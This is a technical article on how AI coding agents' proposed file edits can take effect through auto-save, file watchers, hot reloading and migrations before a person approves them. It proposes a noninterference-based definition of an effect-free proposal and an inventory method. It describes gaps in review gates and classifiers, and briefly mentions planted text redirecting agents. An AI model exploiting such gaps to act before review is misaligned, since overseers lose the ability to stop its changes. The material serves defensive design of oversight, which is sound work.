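# When an AI agent's proposed action has already run: keeping proposals free of effects until they are reviewed

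## How a proposed change can take effect before anyone approves it

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a file editor, a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or a web service. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model, carries out its requests to use tools (tool calls), returns the results and shows the user any requests for approval. Agents misread instructions and write faulty code, and text planted in a file or web page can redirect them, so people commonly supervise them by reviewing what they propose. A proposal is an action or change that the agent has put forward and nobody has yet approved. The review gate is the point where a person or another program approves or rejects it. Committing an approved proposal means making it take effect. Git, the version-control program most developers use, also has a "commit",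 which records a snapshot of the files and is always called a "Git commit" here.

This kind of supervision depends on an agent proposing a change and a reviewer checking it before it takes effect. That order can fail in a live environment, meaning a workspace or service where other programs react to changes as they happen.

A code editor can save an agent's proposed change to disk while still asking the user whether to keep or undo it. Steve reported this problem in version 0.47.8 of Cursor, an AI code editor, in *Agent mode is saving file changes before I can have reviewed / Accepted*. He could reproduce it by asking for any file change and refreshing the page on localhost (the address of a server on one's own machine) before clicking accept. The page already showed the new version. His Python server restarted, his Next.js site reloaded, and when the change contained a bug, the page broke.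 Turning off every auto-save setting he could find did not help.

According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood on September 8, 2026, agents can modify most workspace files without approval, and the changes are saved to disk immediately. Cursor warns that with auto-reload on, changes "might execute before you can review them". An October 2025 version carried much the same warning.

### Conflicting accounts from the makers

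Documentation may well mislead readers about whether an editor applies an agent's changes before they are approved. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs GitHub's Copilot agent among others. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, as of November 22, 2026, pending edits are already on disk, so running the application or its tests uses the changed files. But as of June 10, 2026, a VS Code tutorial, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, said that the changes "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". Microsoft may have corrected the tutorial since then. The November page is the more reliable source, and for any particular version, refreshing the application's page before accepting or rejecting the edits will show whether they have already taken effect.

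The tutorial's sentence may be a leftover from an earlier design. An old VS Code settings reference listed automatic saving of generated changes as an option that was off by default, but this had changed by early 2025. VS Code's *February 2025 (version 1.98)* (2025) explains that the "Accept" and "Discard" buttons were renamed "Keep" and "Undo" because the editor now applies and saves edits as the agent makes them. In the demonstration video, the live preview updates before the user decides to keep the changes. GitHub (2025) announced the same release in nearly the same words, but wrote that Copilot "applies and saves these changes as users keep or undo them". The omission of a few words makes it sound as if the changes are saved when the user clicks.

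Google's agent editor, Antigravity, has caused the same confusion. In the Google developer forum thread *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, ivan_terrible asked how accepting a change differed from ignoring it. Someone replied that the buttons let users audit the agent's work before it affects the build or test environment. ivan_terrible objected that the code was already in the file, and that a Git commit would include it even if no changes had been accepted. This was not disputed in the follow-up reply.

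Settings can also mislead users. In April 2026 a Cursor user, Akrm_Al-Hakimi, set "Auto-Run" to "Ask Every Time" and expected the agent to ask before writing files, but it did not. In the user's thread, *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, Cursor's support replied that the setting covers terminal commands and calls to external tools, not file edits. The user pointed out that the setting's own description includes "file writes", and support conceded the point. Yet in the thread *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, support told a different user that with Auto-Run off the agent should ask before applying changes. Unless the behavior changed between versions, one of those answers is wrong. If another setting, "Inline Diffs", is off, changes apply with no review interface, as support explained in *How to disable auto-keep*.

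### The case for writing at once

Holding every edit back until someone approves it can also cause problems. Another Cursor user, on version 1.1.7, reported roughly this behavior as a bug. The agent's files stayed pending until the user opened and saved each one by hand. Other programs, which read from the disk, found only a placeholder instead of the content, and Git had nothing to record. The user wanted all changes on disk immediately, so that scripts and batch edits would work.

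The agent can also get stuck when an edit isn't saved. In *Agent edits sometimes not saving file to disk*, a user described an edit that reached the editor's memory but not the disk. The agent read the file from disk, found its change missing, and applied the patch again, which had no effect. It then ran the build, which failed, and repeated these steps until the user noticed and saved the file.

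This is a serious argument, because an agent can't compile and run its edits to check them unless they are saved somewhere. But it can save them in a separate copy of the files, outside the folder that a running server is watching. The two groups of users want incompatible things only if there is a single copy.

### One edit from start to finish

Consider a request to change the heading of a page that a development server is serving from the same machine.

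The edit begins as a tool call, which is generated text containing the editing tool's name, the file path and the new wording. The harness holds this call in memory, and discarding it at this point would leave the file and the server unchanged.

An editor keeps an open file in a buffer in memory, and other programs see a change only after a save copies the buffer to disk. According to VS Code's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025), the editor sometimes rewrites a whole file from top to bottom, and because the half-finished versions often do not compile, it suspends auto-save when necessary. Tools can also write to files without going through the buffer. In the thread *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, Cursor's support explained that these direct writes can bypass the editor's normal save. Steve's settings had no effect, probably because he had switched off a mechanism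 that the agent was not using.

Many development servers run a file watcher, which reloads code whenever a file changes on disk. The watcher has no access to the editor's list of pending edits, so it reloads the code whether or not anyone has approved the change. Running the agent in a container does not necessarily prevent this, because in the default setup described in Docker's *Workspace trust*, the agent's changes appear on the host machine immediately.

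The harness also shows the user the change as a diff (the old and new lines), but the server doesn't have to wait while the user reads it.

Finally, the user approves or rejects the change. In VS Code, Keep leaves the file as it is and clears its "pending" mark, while Undo restores the old text. Undo is therefore a second write, and a server watching the file will react to it too.

Harnesses put the gate at different points along this line, and the same harness can move it from one mode to another. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of November 24, 2026, sets out several positions for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, does the same for Codex. For an ordinary edit to a file in the workspace, the positions are these:

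| Product and mode | Approval before the write? | Review after the write |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, default | No, except for configuration files | Keep or Undo, if Inline Diffs is on |
| VS Code, Copilot sessions | Only for files matching patterns marked as sensitive | Keep or Undo |
| Claude Code, Manual | Yes, for most edits | Optional |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits | No | In the editor or through Git |
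| Claude Code, auto | No, except for protected paths | Left to the user |
| Codex, Auto preset | No | Stage or revert in the app's review pane |
| Codex, read-only | Yes | Optional |

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default. A second model, the classifier, then reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user, but ordinary edits in the working directory skip this review. If a server reloads an edited file, the new code runs without a person or the classifier having looked at it. The reload is not a tool call, so the harness has nothing to send for review.

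Codex has a similar gap. In the Auto preset, its sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, keeps the agent's commands off the network unless the user allows it. Those limits apply only to commands that Codex runs. If the user has already started a development server in another window, that server will run the agent's code with whatever access the user gave it.

### Permission to act and permission to keep

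Most of this confusion comes from the word "approve", which can mean either permitting an action, which only makes sense before the write, or agreeing to keep a change that has already been made. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves the action before it runs. With the Keep button, the user approves keeping a change already made, so Microsoft's renaming of the button made its label more accurate.

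You can tell them apart by what happens when nobody answers. A harness that needs permission to act doesn't make the change, while one that only needs permission to keep a change has already made it and leaves it in force. The change may even become permanent without a decision, so a record that someone "kept" it is weak evidence that anyone read it. In VS Code, for example, staging a file for a Git commit automatically keeps its pending edits. An older type of session, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, also has a setting that keeps edits after a countdown.

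Rejecting a change prevents its effects only if the change has not yet taken effect. Suppose an agent edits a start-up script to delete old test accounts but gets the condition wrong. The server reloads and runs the script, which deletes every account. The user then reads the diff, spots the mistake and clicks Undo, which restores the script but not the accounts. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the files, has the same limit. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, it does not reverse completed commands, network requests or deployments.

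Review after the fact can also miss changes. VS Code's list of pending edits covers only changes made with supported editing tools. If the agent changes a file by running a shell command, VS Code shows no Keep or Undo option for it, and the user has to find the change through Git.

Permission to keep a change is still useful. For a file that no program reads until someone builds the project, it protects the user almost as well as permission to act, with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic concedes that users cannot start a large task and walk away if they must approve every write. VS Code warns that people who approve command after command stop paying attention to what they approve, and a prompt approved by reflex no longer works as a check. Problems arise when a product asks for permission to keep a change and the user believes they are giving permission to act. One Cursor user, in *Why does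 Cursor apply diffs immediately before the user accepts them?*, thought the changes were tentative until accepted, then rebuilt an app and found them already live.

At the least, a harness can label whether a change is awaiting approval or has already run. Wazuh's *Changes and approvals* describes an agent for a security-monitoring product whose log does this. The log shows a command that would change something as a "pending proposal" if an administrator has yet to decide, and as an "applied entry" if it ran immediately.

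### The order of the work

A correct label does not stop a change from taking effect, though. A team that wants real permission to act in a live environment has more to build, in a particular order. It first defines what a proposal must not disturb, and for how long, because "no effects" is too vague to check. Then it lists the triggers, meaning anything that starts work automatically when a file, branch or record changes, and gives the agent a place to write and test where none of them can fire. Next, it tests this containment by making proposals, rejecting them and looking for traces, since the evidence above suggests that product pages and setting names are a poor guide to what a harness does. The commit comes last and needs separate care, because files can change after a reviewer reads the diff and before the approved version goes live.

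## Defining a proposal without effects

People who call an agent's proposal harmless may mean that nothing ran, that the real files are unchanged, that everything can be undone, or that nobody could tell the agent had proposed anything. Even an ordinary action can be harmless in one of these senses but not in another.

### Nothing ran

Under this definition, a proposal has no effects as long as the agent has run no shell or database commands. Its great advantage is that a harness can enforce it exactly, because every command the agent issues passes through the harness, which can hold it until someone approves. Commands also cause much of the worst damage, such as deleting a directory. Cursor's "Ask Every Time" setting, as its support staff first described it, worked similarly.

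An edit to a watched file breaks the definition. In Steve's report, the server ran the new code without any command from the agent.

The loose version lets through effects that matter. A stricter version would hold back every tool call, including edits. That protects the server, but it also stops the agent from testing its code in a sealed copy of the project, where running it would affect nobody.

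### The real files are unchanged

A team can instead count a proposal as free of effects if the agent works in a private copy and the original files stay identical byte for byte. This definition allows testing, rules out Steve's case and is easy to check. It is probably good enough for a program that runs on one machine and contacts nothing else.

Programs can affect each other in many ways without changing the project's files. For example, a web search sends the query to the search company. Tests run in a private copy of the project can still send a real email if the copy contains a working password for the mail service.

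The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, faced this problem when they designed a dry run, which reports what a change would do without making it. In their design (Kubernetes, 2018), a dry run would proceed like a normal request, except that the storage layer would not save the result. But before a request reaches storage, it passes through plug-ins called admission controllers, which check or alter it, and some of these have side effects. The quota controller, for example, adjusts the available quota using the values in the request, so skipping the final write was not enough. The developers planned to check every built-in controller, change the ones with side effects, and refuse any dry run that involved an external plug-in that did not support dry runs.

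### Everything is reversible

This definition lets the agent do anything that someone can later reverse. At its best, the agent works under real conditions, and approval requires no further work because the change is already in place. The model for this definition is the database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a transaction fails, the database discards its changes, normally before other users have seen them.

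Even in a database, rolling back a transaction does not undo every effect. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a sequence is a counter that supplies unique numbers for new rows. Suppose the last order was number 41, and an agent inserts a new order inside a transaction, which the counter numbers 42. If the user rejects the proposal, the transaction rolls back and the row disappears. But according to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, the database does not reclaim the number, so the next order will be number 43. This design keeps transactions that use the same counter from blocking one another, but the documentation warns that sequences cannot provide numbering without gaps. The gaps hardly matter for most tables, but they are a problem for a company whose invoice numbers must be consecutive.

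Restoring an agent to a checkpoint leaves many effects in place. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) models an agent system as a set of processes plus an outside world, which contains whatever a rollback does not directly restore. Even a checkpoint of every process may not restore everything the agent's work depends on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that few systems can roll back at all, and fewer still can undo an external effect such as a payment.

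Reversing an action also cannot undo what others saw before the reversal. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about speculative calls, which an agent's software issues on a guess, before the agent has decided it needs them. If an outside observer keeps its own records, no clean-up after the call can remove what it has recorded.

### No observer can tell

An observer is any person, program or outside service that could notice the agent had made a proposal. If no observer can tell that a proposal was made, nobody has received a query, reloaded a page or skipped an order number because of it. This definition rules out all the failures above but still allows tests in a sealed copy.

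Taken literally, though, the definition is impossible to satisfy. A reviewer has to see a proposal to reject it, and showing it to them is already an effect. Producing the proposal also takes processor time and disk space, which may slow other programs slightly. Mohammadi and colleagues note that another customer on the same shared system might be able to observe how full a cache is or how long requests wait in a queue. If every such trace counts as an effect, every system fails, and the definition can't distinguish a good review gate from a bad one.

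It needs limits, then. Computer security has had a precise version of the underlying idea for more than forty years.

### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted to define what it means for one group of a computer's users to have no effect on another. A standard example is a system with security levels, where nothing users with top-secret clearance do should change what unclassified users see.

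They treat the system as a simple machine that is always in some state. A user's command moves it to a new state, and each state determines what each user sees, such as the contents of a screen.

Now take any history of commands, with each command labelled by the user who issued it, and note what some user *u* sees at the end. Then delete every command that came from a group *G*, run the shortened history from the same starting state, and look again at what *u* sees. If *u* sees the same thing both times, whatever history one starts with, then *G* does not interfere with *u*. Writing $w$ for the full history and $p_G(w)$ for the history without *G*'s commands, the condition is

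$$\text{view}_u(w) = \text{view}_u(p_G(w)) \quad \text{for every history } w.$$

A variant deletes only certain commands. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, these are the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with *u*, and F did not exist at the start, then *u* will find that F doesn't exist, whatever other people have done with it. An agent's private copy of a project should likewise be invisible to a running server.

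Because the definition compares two histories instead of forbidding particular kinds of act, it avoids the trouble with "nothing ran" and "the real files are unchanged". The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". However, no single log can show that a system satisfies the definition, because a log records only one of the two histories.

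A review gate also needs an exception, since approved proposals are supposed to have effects. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this by attaching conditions. In their example, a user tries a command without permission, an authorized colleague then grants permission, and the user tries again. The policy requires everyone to see exactly what they would have seen if the failed attempt had never happened, but it allows the later attempt to take effect. If the user is an agent and the colleague is a reviewer, this is very nearly a review gate.

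The agent influences the live system through the reviewer. A policy can permit influence from agent to reviewer and from reviewer to live system, and still forbid any direct route. If influence always carried over from one party to the next, the agent's indirect influence would count as interfering with the system, but Goguen and Meseguer did not assume this. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, credits a 1992 report from the research institute SRI International with what he considers the accepted treatment of such cases.

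The 1982 model covers only what the system itself shows its users, so it leaves out outside observers such as a search company that receives an agent's query. Mohammadi and colleagues fill this gap for speculative calls. For each kind of observer, they compare what it could recover from all the calls the agent sent with what it would have recovered if the agent had sent only the calls it ended up using. The comparison has to be with a run in which the unused calls never happened because, as they point out, deleting those calls from the log would not remove their effects on timing, caches and rate limits.

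### The working definition

The definition that follows is a synthesis of these two ideas and not an established standard. First choose a list $L$ of observers and a time window $T$, which opens when the agent makes the proposal and closes some time after its rejection. Let $V_i^T$ be everything that observer $i$ sees during the window, in the respects that the list specifies. The proposal is effect-free if, for every observer $i$ in $L$,

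$$V_i^T(\text{propose, then reject}) = V_i^T(\text{never proposed}).$$

The two runs start from the same state and differ only in the proposal and its consequences. A proposal that nobody answers should count as rejected, because otherwise it could have effects while the reviewer is away.

A view is a record of the whole window, not a snapshot at the end. For example, if a live edit were made and then undone, snapshots of the file would match, but the server's record would contain two extra reloads.

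Real systems also vary from run to run even without an agent. Requests may arrive in a different order, or a background job may start a second later. In practice, "equal" has to mean that the two views differ no more than views from two runs without a proposal would.

Equality is a stricter test than asking what an observer could infer. Someone who sees order 43 follow order 41 cannot conclude that an agent's proposal was rejected, because PostgreSQL also leaves gaps for other reasons, such as an insert that conflicts with an existing row. Under the equality test, the gap still counts as an effect unless the team leaves order numbers out of the view. Equality seems the better default because a team can check it by comparing records, whereas what an observer can infer depends on what else they know.

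### Choosing the observers

No general rule determines who belongs on the list. Goguen and Meseguer thought the same about security in general, because organizations have different needs and someone has to identify them before writing a formal requirement.

The list should also state which observations count for each observer. For a development server, these might be the files it reads, how often it restarts and the content of its responses, but not response times to the millisecond. Processor time and disk use will always change, so to keep the definition workable, the team doesn't count small changes in them. If a test run fills the disk and the server stops responding, that still counts because it changes the server's responses.

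The user is an awkward case because the user is often the reviewer and has to see the proposal. For this definition, it makes sense to count everything the user sees, such as the working files and the page open in the browser, except the approval screen.

Running services, including databases, build services and the development server, belong on nearly every list because they react automatically. Colleagues belong on the list wherever the agent has access to something shared. For example, a colleague who pulls a half-finished change from a shared branch may build on it before the reviewer rejects it.

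Outside providers are the hardest to deal with, because the team can't inspect or delete their records. When an outside company hosts the language model, that company receives the user's request and the agent's proposal before any gate can act. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that this provider can be trusted. A team that makes the same assumption should write it down next to the list.

Their measurements give some idea of how much observers differ. On 30 tasks, they had a language model guess the sensitive subject of the user's request from what each kind of observer would have seen. With results pooled across the twelve ways of handling speculative calls that they compared, the model guessed correctly 26% of the time from the service provider's view. It was correct 24% of the time from the agent system's own log, even though the log contained only 20-character summaries of each value. From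 network traffic alone it was correct 4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

A neighbor sharing a cache was harder to assess, because it identified all nine subjects tested when its probes were built by hand from the list of possible subjects, but none when it had to learn the probes from other examples. On these figures, an internal log that colleagues can read deserves nearly as much attention as an outside provider. The network result is less reassuring than it looks, because none of the server names in the test gave away the topic.

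### The agent as an observer

Testing a proposal can also affect the agent itself, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent tests a proposed script in a sealed copy of a database, and the output includes a customer's password. The user rejects the script and the harness deletes the copy. But the password is still in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step, and the agent could include it in its next web search.

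Some recovery systems deliberately preserve an agent's memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, but adds a "rewind memory" with information from the previous attempts. This makes sense because a reviewer who has explained why a proposal was wrong doesn't want to see it again.

Memory can also mislead an agent after a correct rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) analyzes a failure in which picking up a hand towel had blocked the agent's progress. The system restored the state from before the agent picked it up, but the agent immediately took the same path again, and its retained notes steered it away from a cloth that would have been a valid choice.

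One compromise is to let the agent remember that the user rejected the proposal, and why, but to remove any results that the rejected action returned. The agent's view, as used in the definition, then includes results but not the reviewer's comments. If a harness can't separate results from comments, it can start a new session after a rejection that involved sensitive data. When a user rejects an action before it runs, there are no results to remove.

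### Choosing the window

A window that closes too early will miss slow effects. The gap in the order numbers appears only when someone places the next order, which might be days later. A nightly backup may copy a file that the agent created in the afternoon and deleted the next morning.

If the window is very long, small differences in a busy system lead to others, and after a few months nobody could say which of them came from a proposal. A reasonable rule is to wait until the slowest process that could react has run at least once after the rejection. If that is a nightly job, the window should extend a little more than a day past the rejection.

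### "Safe" requests on the web

It would be convenient to skip all this for actions that only read, and the web has long had a rule of this kind. Programs communicate with web servers through HTTP, a protocol in which every request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. *RFC 9110*, the standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in June 2022, classes GET and a few other methods as "safe".

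A method is safe if the client, the program that sends the request, does not ask for or expect any change on the server. The server may still change. Most servers log each request, and under the standard, a request is still safe even though the log might eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Following an advertisement is also a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser. These requests are safe because the client didn't ask for the side effects and "cannot be held accountable" for them.

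"Safe" is therefore mainly a rule about responsibility, which lets search engines crawl the web and browsers load pages in advance without fear of causing harm. The working definition instead depends on what observers see, regardless of who is responsible. A GET request to a search engine is safe under the standard, but it is not effect-free if the search company is one of the listed observers.

The rule also depends on website owners following it. Some sites perform actions through addresses such as "page?do=delete", and a program that automatically follows every link will trigger them. The IETF requires owners to block such actions when the request uses a safe method, but an agent cannot know whether a particular owner has done so.

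The same standard calls a method idempotent if sending a request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. This definition also covers only what the client asked for, so the server may log every repetition.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) still uses "safe" in this sense for a new method that sends long or complicated searches. The server may create new web resources in response, for example to hold the results. A "safe" or read-only label is therefore at best a partial guarantee that an agent's proposal has no effects, since read-only calls still disclose what the agent is looking for.

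### Six actions compared

The table applies the four definitions to six actions. The last column uses the working definition, with running services, colleagues and outside providers on the list of observers and a window that ends a week after the rejection. It counts the content that observers receive and ignores small changes in timing and disk use. The test run has no access to the network or to shared services, and the draft email is saved in the drafts folder of an online mail provider.

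| Action | Did the agent run no commands? | Are the real files unchanged? | Is it reversible? | Do the listed observers see the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in a private copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live edit, later undone | Yes | Only after the undo | The text is, but not what the code did | No, the server reloads twice |
| Web search | Yes | Yes | No | No, the provider has the query |
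| Test run in a private copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft email | Yes | Yes | Mostly, by deleting the draft | No, the provider has the text |
| Rolled-back database insert | No | Yes | The row is, but not the counter | No, if anyone adds a row that week |

The definition "nothing ran" is the least accurate for these cases. It accepts the live edit, the search and the draft, which all have effects, and rejects the test run, which has none. The definition "the real files are unchanged" correctly accepts the test run, but it also wrongly accepts the search, the draft and the insert.

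The harness can easily keep the draft email free of effects by storing the text on the user's machine and sending it to the mail provider only after approval. This doesn't work for the search, because the agent has to send the search provider a query to get results.

Adding the agent to the list would change the result for the test run, because the agent learns whether its code works. Most teams will want to accept that, since that is why they run tests, but they should keep passwords and customer records out of the copy.

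Even the private edit passes only if the copy is private. If the copy sits in a folder that a backup program uploads to the cloud, the backup company receives every draft the agent writes, including those the user later rejects.

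## Finding what reacts to a change on the developer's machine

Most triggers on a developer's machine were there before the agent. Developers install tools that respond to every saved file so they don't have to type the same commands all day, and after a few months most couldn't name all the ones they have running. This rarely matters when a person saves files by hand, because they have already decided to run the code, but an agent's edits set off the same tools before anyone has made that decision.

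### From a write to a reaction

On Linux, file watchers usually rely on inotify, a service of the kernel (the core of the operating system). According to the Linux man page *inotify(7)*, a watcher first creates an inotify instance, which works as a queue of events, and then adds a watch for each file or directory it needs to follow. When any program writes to a watched file, the kernel adds an event to the queue, and it adds another when the program closes the file. The watcher waits for an event, reads it and starts its work.

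Inotify events don't include the user or process that made the change. A server that relies on them therefore can't ignore the agent's writes and react only to the user's.

Inotify can also miss changes. A watch on a directory doesn't cover its subdirectories, so a tool that follows a whole project has to add a watch for each one. If an agent creates a directory and fills it quickly, it may create some files before the tool adds the watch. The kernel also drops events when the queue is full. Inotify doesn't report changes that another machine makes on a shared network drive, or that a program makes by mapping a file into memory.

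These gaps are not reliable protection. If the watcher misses an event, the changed file is still on disk, and the server will load it the next time it restarts for some other reason.

After the first event, most watchers wait briefly, because even a plain save produces several events. The bundler webpack, which combines a site's source files for the browser, groups changes made within 20 milliseconds by default, according to webpack's *Watch and WatchOptions*. For Rspack, a similar tool, *Watch* lists a default of 5 milliseconds. Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications, checks for changes once a second and then waits until 400 milliseconds pass without another change. These waits are long enough to group the events from one save but too short for anyone to review a diff.

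### Auto-save

A file watcher can't detect text in an editor's buffer until something saves it. By default, VS Code leaves saving to the user, but its *Basic editing* page lists three ways to automate it. The editor can save after a delay (1,000 milliseconds unless the user changes it), when the user moves out of the file, or when the user leaves the VS Code window.

With the last two, reviewing an edit can trigger a save. If an agent's edit is unsaved in an open file, the editor may save it when the user clicks on the chat panel to read the agent's explanation or switches to the browser to look at the current page.

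VS Code also copies unsaved text to its own backup folder so that it can restore the text after a crash. A development server is unlikely to watch that folder, but a program that backs up the user's home directory may well copy it.

### Hot reloading and restarts

Once a development server detects a change, it can restart the application or replace only the part that changed. Replacing only that part is called hot reloading, or hot module replacement. *Hot reloading*, a page in the documentation for the JavaScript toolkit Bun, defines it as updating modules (the files that make up the program) in a running application "without a full page reload", which preserves the application's state.

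Vite's *HMR API* describes how Vite, a popular development server for websites, responds when a file changes. Vite follows the chain of modules that import the file upward until it finds one that accepts updates. The browser runs the old version's clean-up function, if the developer wrote one, and then loads and runs the new code. If no module in the chain accepts the update, Vite reloads the whole page.

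Keeping the application's state is convenient for a developer, but it can prevent Undo from restoring the page. Suppose the agent's version of a module starts a timer that sends a request every second but has no clean-up function. When the user clicks Undo, Vite loads the original module, but the timer keeps running. Vite also passes a data object from each version of a module to the next, so the original may start with values that the rejected version left behind. Refreshing the page stops the timer and clears those values.

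Spring Boot's development add-on, DevTools, instead restarts the application whenever a file changes on the classpath, the set of locations from which Java loads compiled code and other resources, according to Spring Boot's *Developer Tools*. DevTools relies on the code editor to compile the source and copy the results there. An edit to a Java file therefore triggers compilation, which then triggers the restart, and a team can disable either step.

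DevTools also has an optional remote mode. A program on the developer's machine uploads each changed file to an application running elsewhere and restarts that application if necessary. Spring Boot's documentation warns against enabling this mode in production, but if it is enabled on a shared test server, an unapproved edit on one laptop could change the application for the whole team.

### Tools that run code to check it

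A language server is a background program that supplies an editor with error messages and suggestions. Some language servers run parts of the project as well as analyzing its code, so leaving one running may not be safe.

rust-analyzer, a language server for the programming language Rust, is a well-documented case. Rust projects can contain build scripts, which are small programs that run before the rest of the code is compiled, and procedural macros, which generate code during compilation. According to rust-analyzer's *Configuration*, the default settings run a project's build scripts, run them again when someone saves a change to their source, and check the project with the compiler after every save. A build script is an ordinary program, so it can delete files or contact a server. If an agent edits one in an open project, the script may run even though the agent issued no command and no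 development server is running.

rust-analyzer runs macros by default because it otherwise couldn't tell what code they generate and would report errors in correct programs. But its *Security* page states that it "assumes that all code is trusted", and that assumption doesn't suit an agent's unreviewed draft. The code editor RustRover has a safe mode that blocks build scripts, macros and automatic file watchers. According to JetBrains' *Project security*, this mode also disables the compiler and version control, so it suits reading a project better than working on it.

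Test watchers, which rerun a project's tests after each save, are more obvious because their purpose is to run code, but they can still have unexpected effects. In a Spring Boot project, Liquibase, a tool for changing a database's structure, applies its changes by default before the tests as well as when the application starts. Whether this matters depends on which database the test settings point to.

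### Files that are live settings

Some tools reread their settings files whenever those files change, so editing one can change what a running tool does next, including which programs it starts. For example, rust-analyzer refreshes its information about a project when the main settings file changes, and other files in the project folder can determine which compiler it runs.

According to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, in 2025 Cursor acted on suggested changes to a settings file before the user had accepted or rejected them. Its maker later fixed the flaw.

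For such files, asking the user whether to keep a change comes too late, and some editors now ask before making it. GitHub (2025) announced that from version 1.104 of VS Code, the agent asks for confirmation before it changes certain sensitive files. The user can define these files with patterns. An example in the current documentation automatically approves all edits except those to JSON files in `.vscode` folders, which hold the editor's settings, and to `.env` files, which often hold passwords.

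This safeguard is useful but limited. According to VS Code's documentation, the rules apply to supported editing tools and don't stop every write made through a terminal command. If the user has allowed everything, the agent can edit the files without asking. The patterns also protect only the files someone thought to list, which is another reason to find out which files in a project are live.

### States that nobody proposed

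A proposal that changes $n$ files usually reaches the disk one file at a time, so the project passes through $n - 1$ mixed states before it matches the proposed version. A server may load any of these states, but the reviewer's diff shows only the old version and the final one.

A mixed state can be worse than either the old code or the new code. Suppose a shop's software calculates prices in dollars in one file and charges the customer in another. The agent proposes to switch both files to cents. Once it has changed the first file, a $20 item has a price of 2,000, which the second file still treats as dollars. Until the agent changes the second file, the running application will try to charge $2,000. If the user later rejects the proposal, undoing it one file at a time creates a mixed state again.

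Even a single file can be half changed when a server reloads it, as a Cursor user described in the forum thread *Suggestion*. Cursor sometimes took "the best part of a minute" to apply a change, adding lines every second or two while auto-save kept running, so servers that reload automatically, such as Flask and Vite, could pick up partial edits. At best the server reported an error and had to be restarted, but the user warned that at worst the result could be "dangerously data-mangling". The user asked Cursor to suspend auto-save until a change was ready to accept or reject, so that servers would load only complete changes. VS Code does much the same during some rewrites, but the complete edit still reaches the disk before the user decides whether to accept it.

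Makers of build tools have long known about the problem. Rolldown, another bundler, has an option to delay rebuilding in projects where a tool regenerates many files slowly, because rebuilding after the first change could produce "a broken intermediate build". By default, it adds no delay beyond a small one in the underlying watcher.

Mixed states can also mislead the agent. *The Hot-Reload Loop Your Coding Agent Polluted*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes an agent that changes one file, sees an error because it has not yet changed a second, and "fixes" the first file to remove the error. The error would have disappeared once the agent changed the second file. The post includes no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would leave the reviewer with a strange edit made in response to an error that no longer exists.

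The post's explanation of the timing, that agents write so fast that the watcher never finds a quiet moment, is less convincing. A watcher that waits for quiet would then wait until the agent had finished, as it should. The greater danger is probably a gap of a few seconds between two edits while the model generates the next tool call. That is far longer than the waits built into these tools, so the server has plenty of time to load the first edit without the second.

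### Which reactions last

For each trigger, it helps to ask whether restoring the old file and letting the trigger react again would put everything back. If a browser repaints a page after a stylesheet edit, undoing the edit makes it repaint the page as before. A compiler likewise overwrites its earlier output. These reactions are harmless for most purposes, although a team that lists server restarts among its observed effects would still have to count a restart.

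Many projects keep database changes as numbered scripts called migrations, which add or remove tables and columns. According to Spring Boot's *Database Initialization*, an application that uses the migration tool Flyway runs these scripts when it starts. DevTools restarts the application when files on the classpath change, and the default folder for migrations is on the classpath.

Together, these two features can turn a proposed file into a lasting change. Suppose an agent writes a migration that deletes a column of old email addresses. The code editor copies the file to the classpath, DevTools restarts the application, and Flyway runs the script. When the user clicks Undo, the file disappears and the application restarts again, but this does not restore the addresses.

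Sometimes the restart itself does the damage, whatever the edit contained. By default, a Spring Boot application with an embedded database (one that runs inside the application) and no migration tool creates its tables when it starts and drops them when it stops. A developer who has spent the morning entering test data could lose it because an agent corrected a spelling mistake in a Java file.

Reloaded code might also send an email or post to a team's chat when it starts, and changing the file again won't unsend the message.

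### Taking the inventory

The inventory is a table of what starts when each kind of file changes. Making one takes perhaps an afternoon for an ordinary project. The trial edits set off real triggers, so it is best to first connect the application to a disposable database and replace any working passwords for mail or payment services with dummy ones.

Start by listing the processes that watch files. On Linux, the Linux man-pages point to `/proc/pid/fdinfo`, where `pid` is a process's number, as the place where the kernel shows an inotify instance's watches. This command searches every process the user is allowed to inspect:

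`grep -l inotify /proc/[0-9]*/fdinfo/*`

The number in each resulting path identifies a process. The list leaves out tools that check the disk at intervals, such as DevTools, and programs that read a file only when they need it. A watcher may also be missing because it failed to start. Watchexec's *Linux inotify limits* explains that all of a user's applications share the same limits on watches, so one large project can use up the allowance.

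The next step is a harmless edit with a unique mark, such as a comment containing `inventory-0417`. A comment shows which tools react to a save, but checking whether the new code runs requires a line that writes the mark to the log. It is best for the agent to make the edit with its usual tool, because an edit typed by hand may be written to disk differently.

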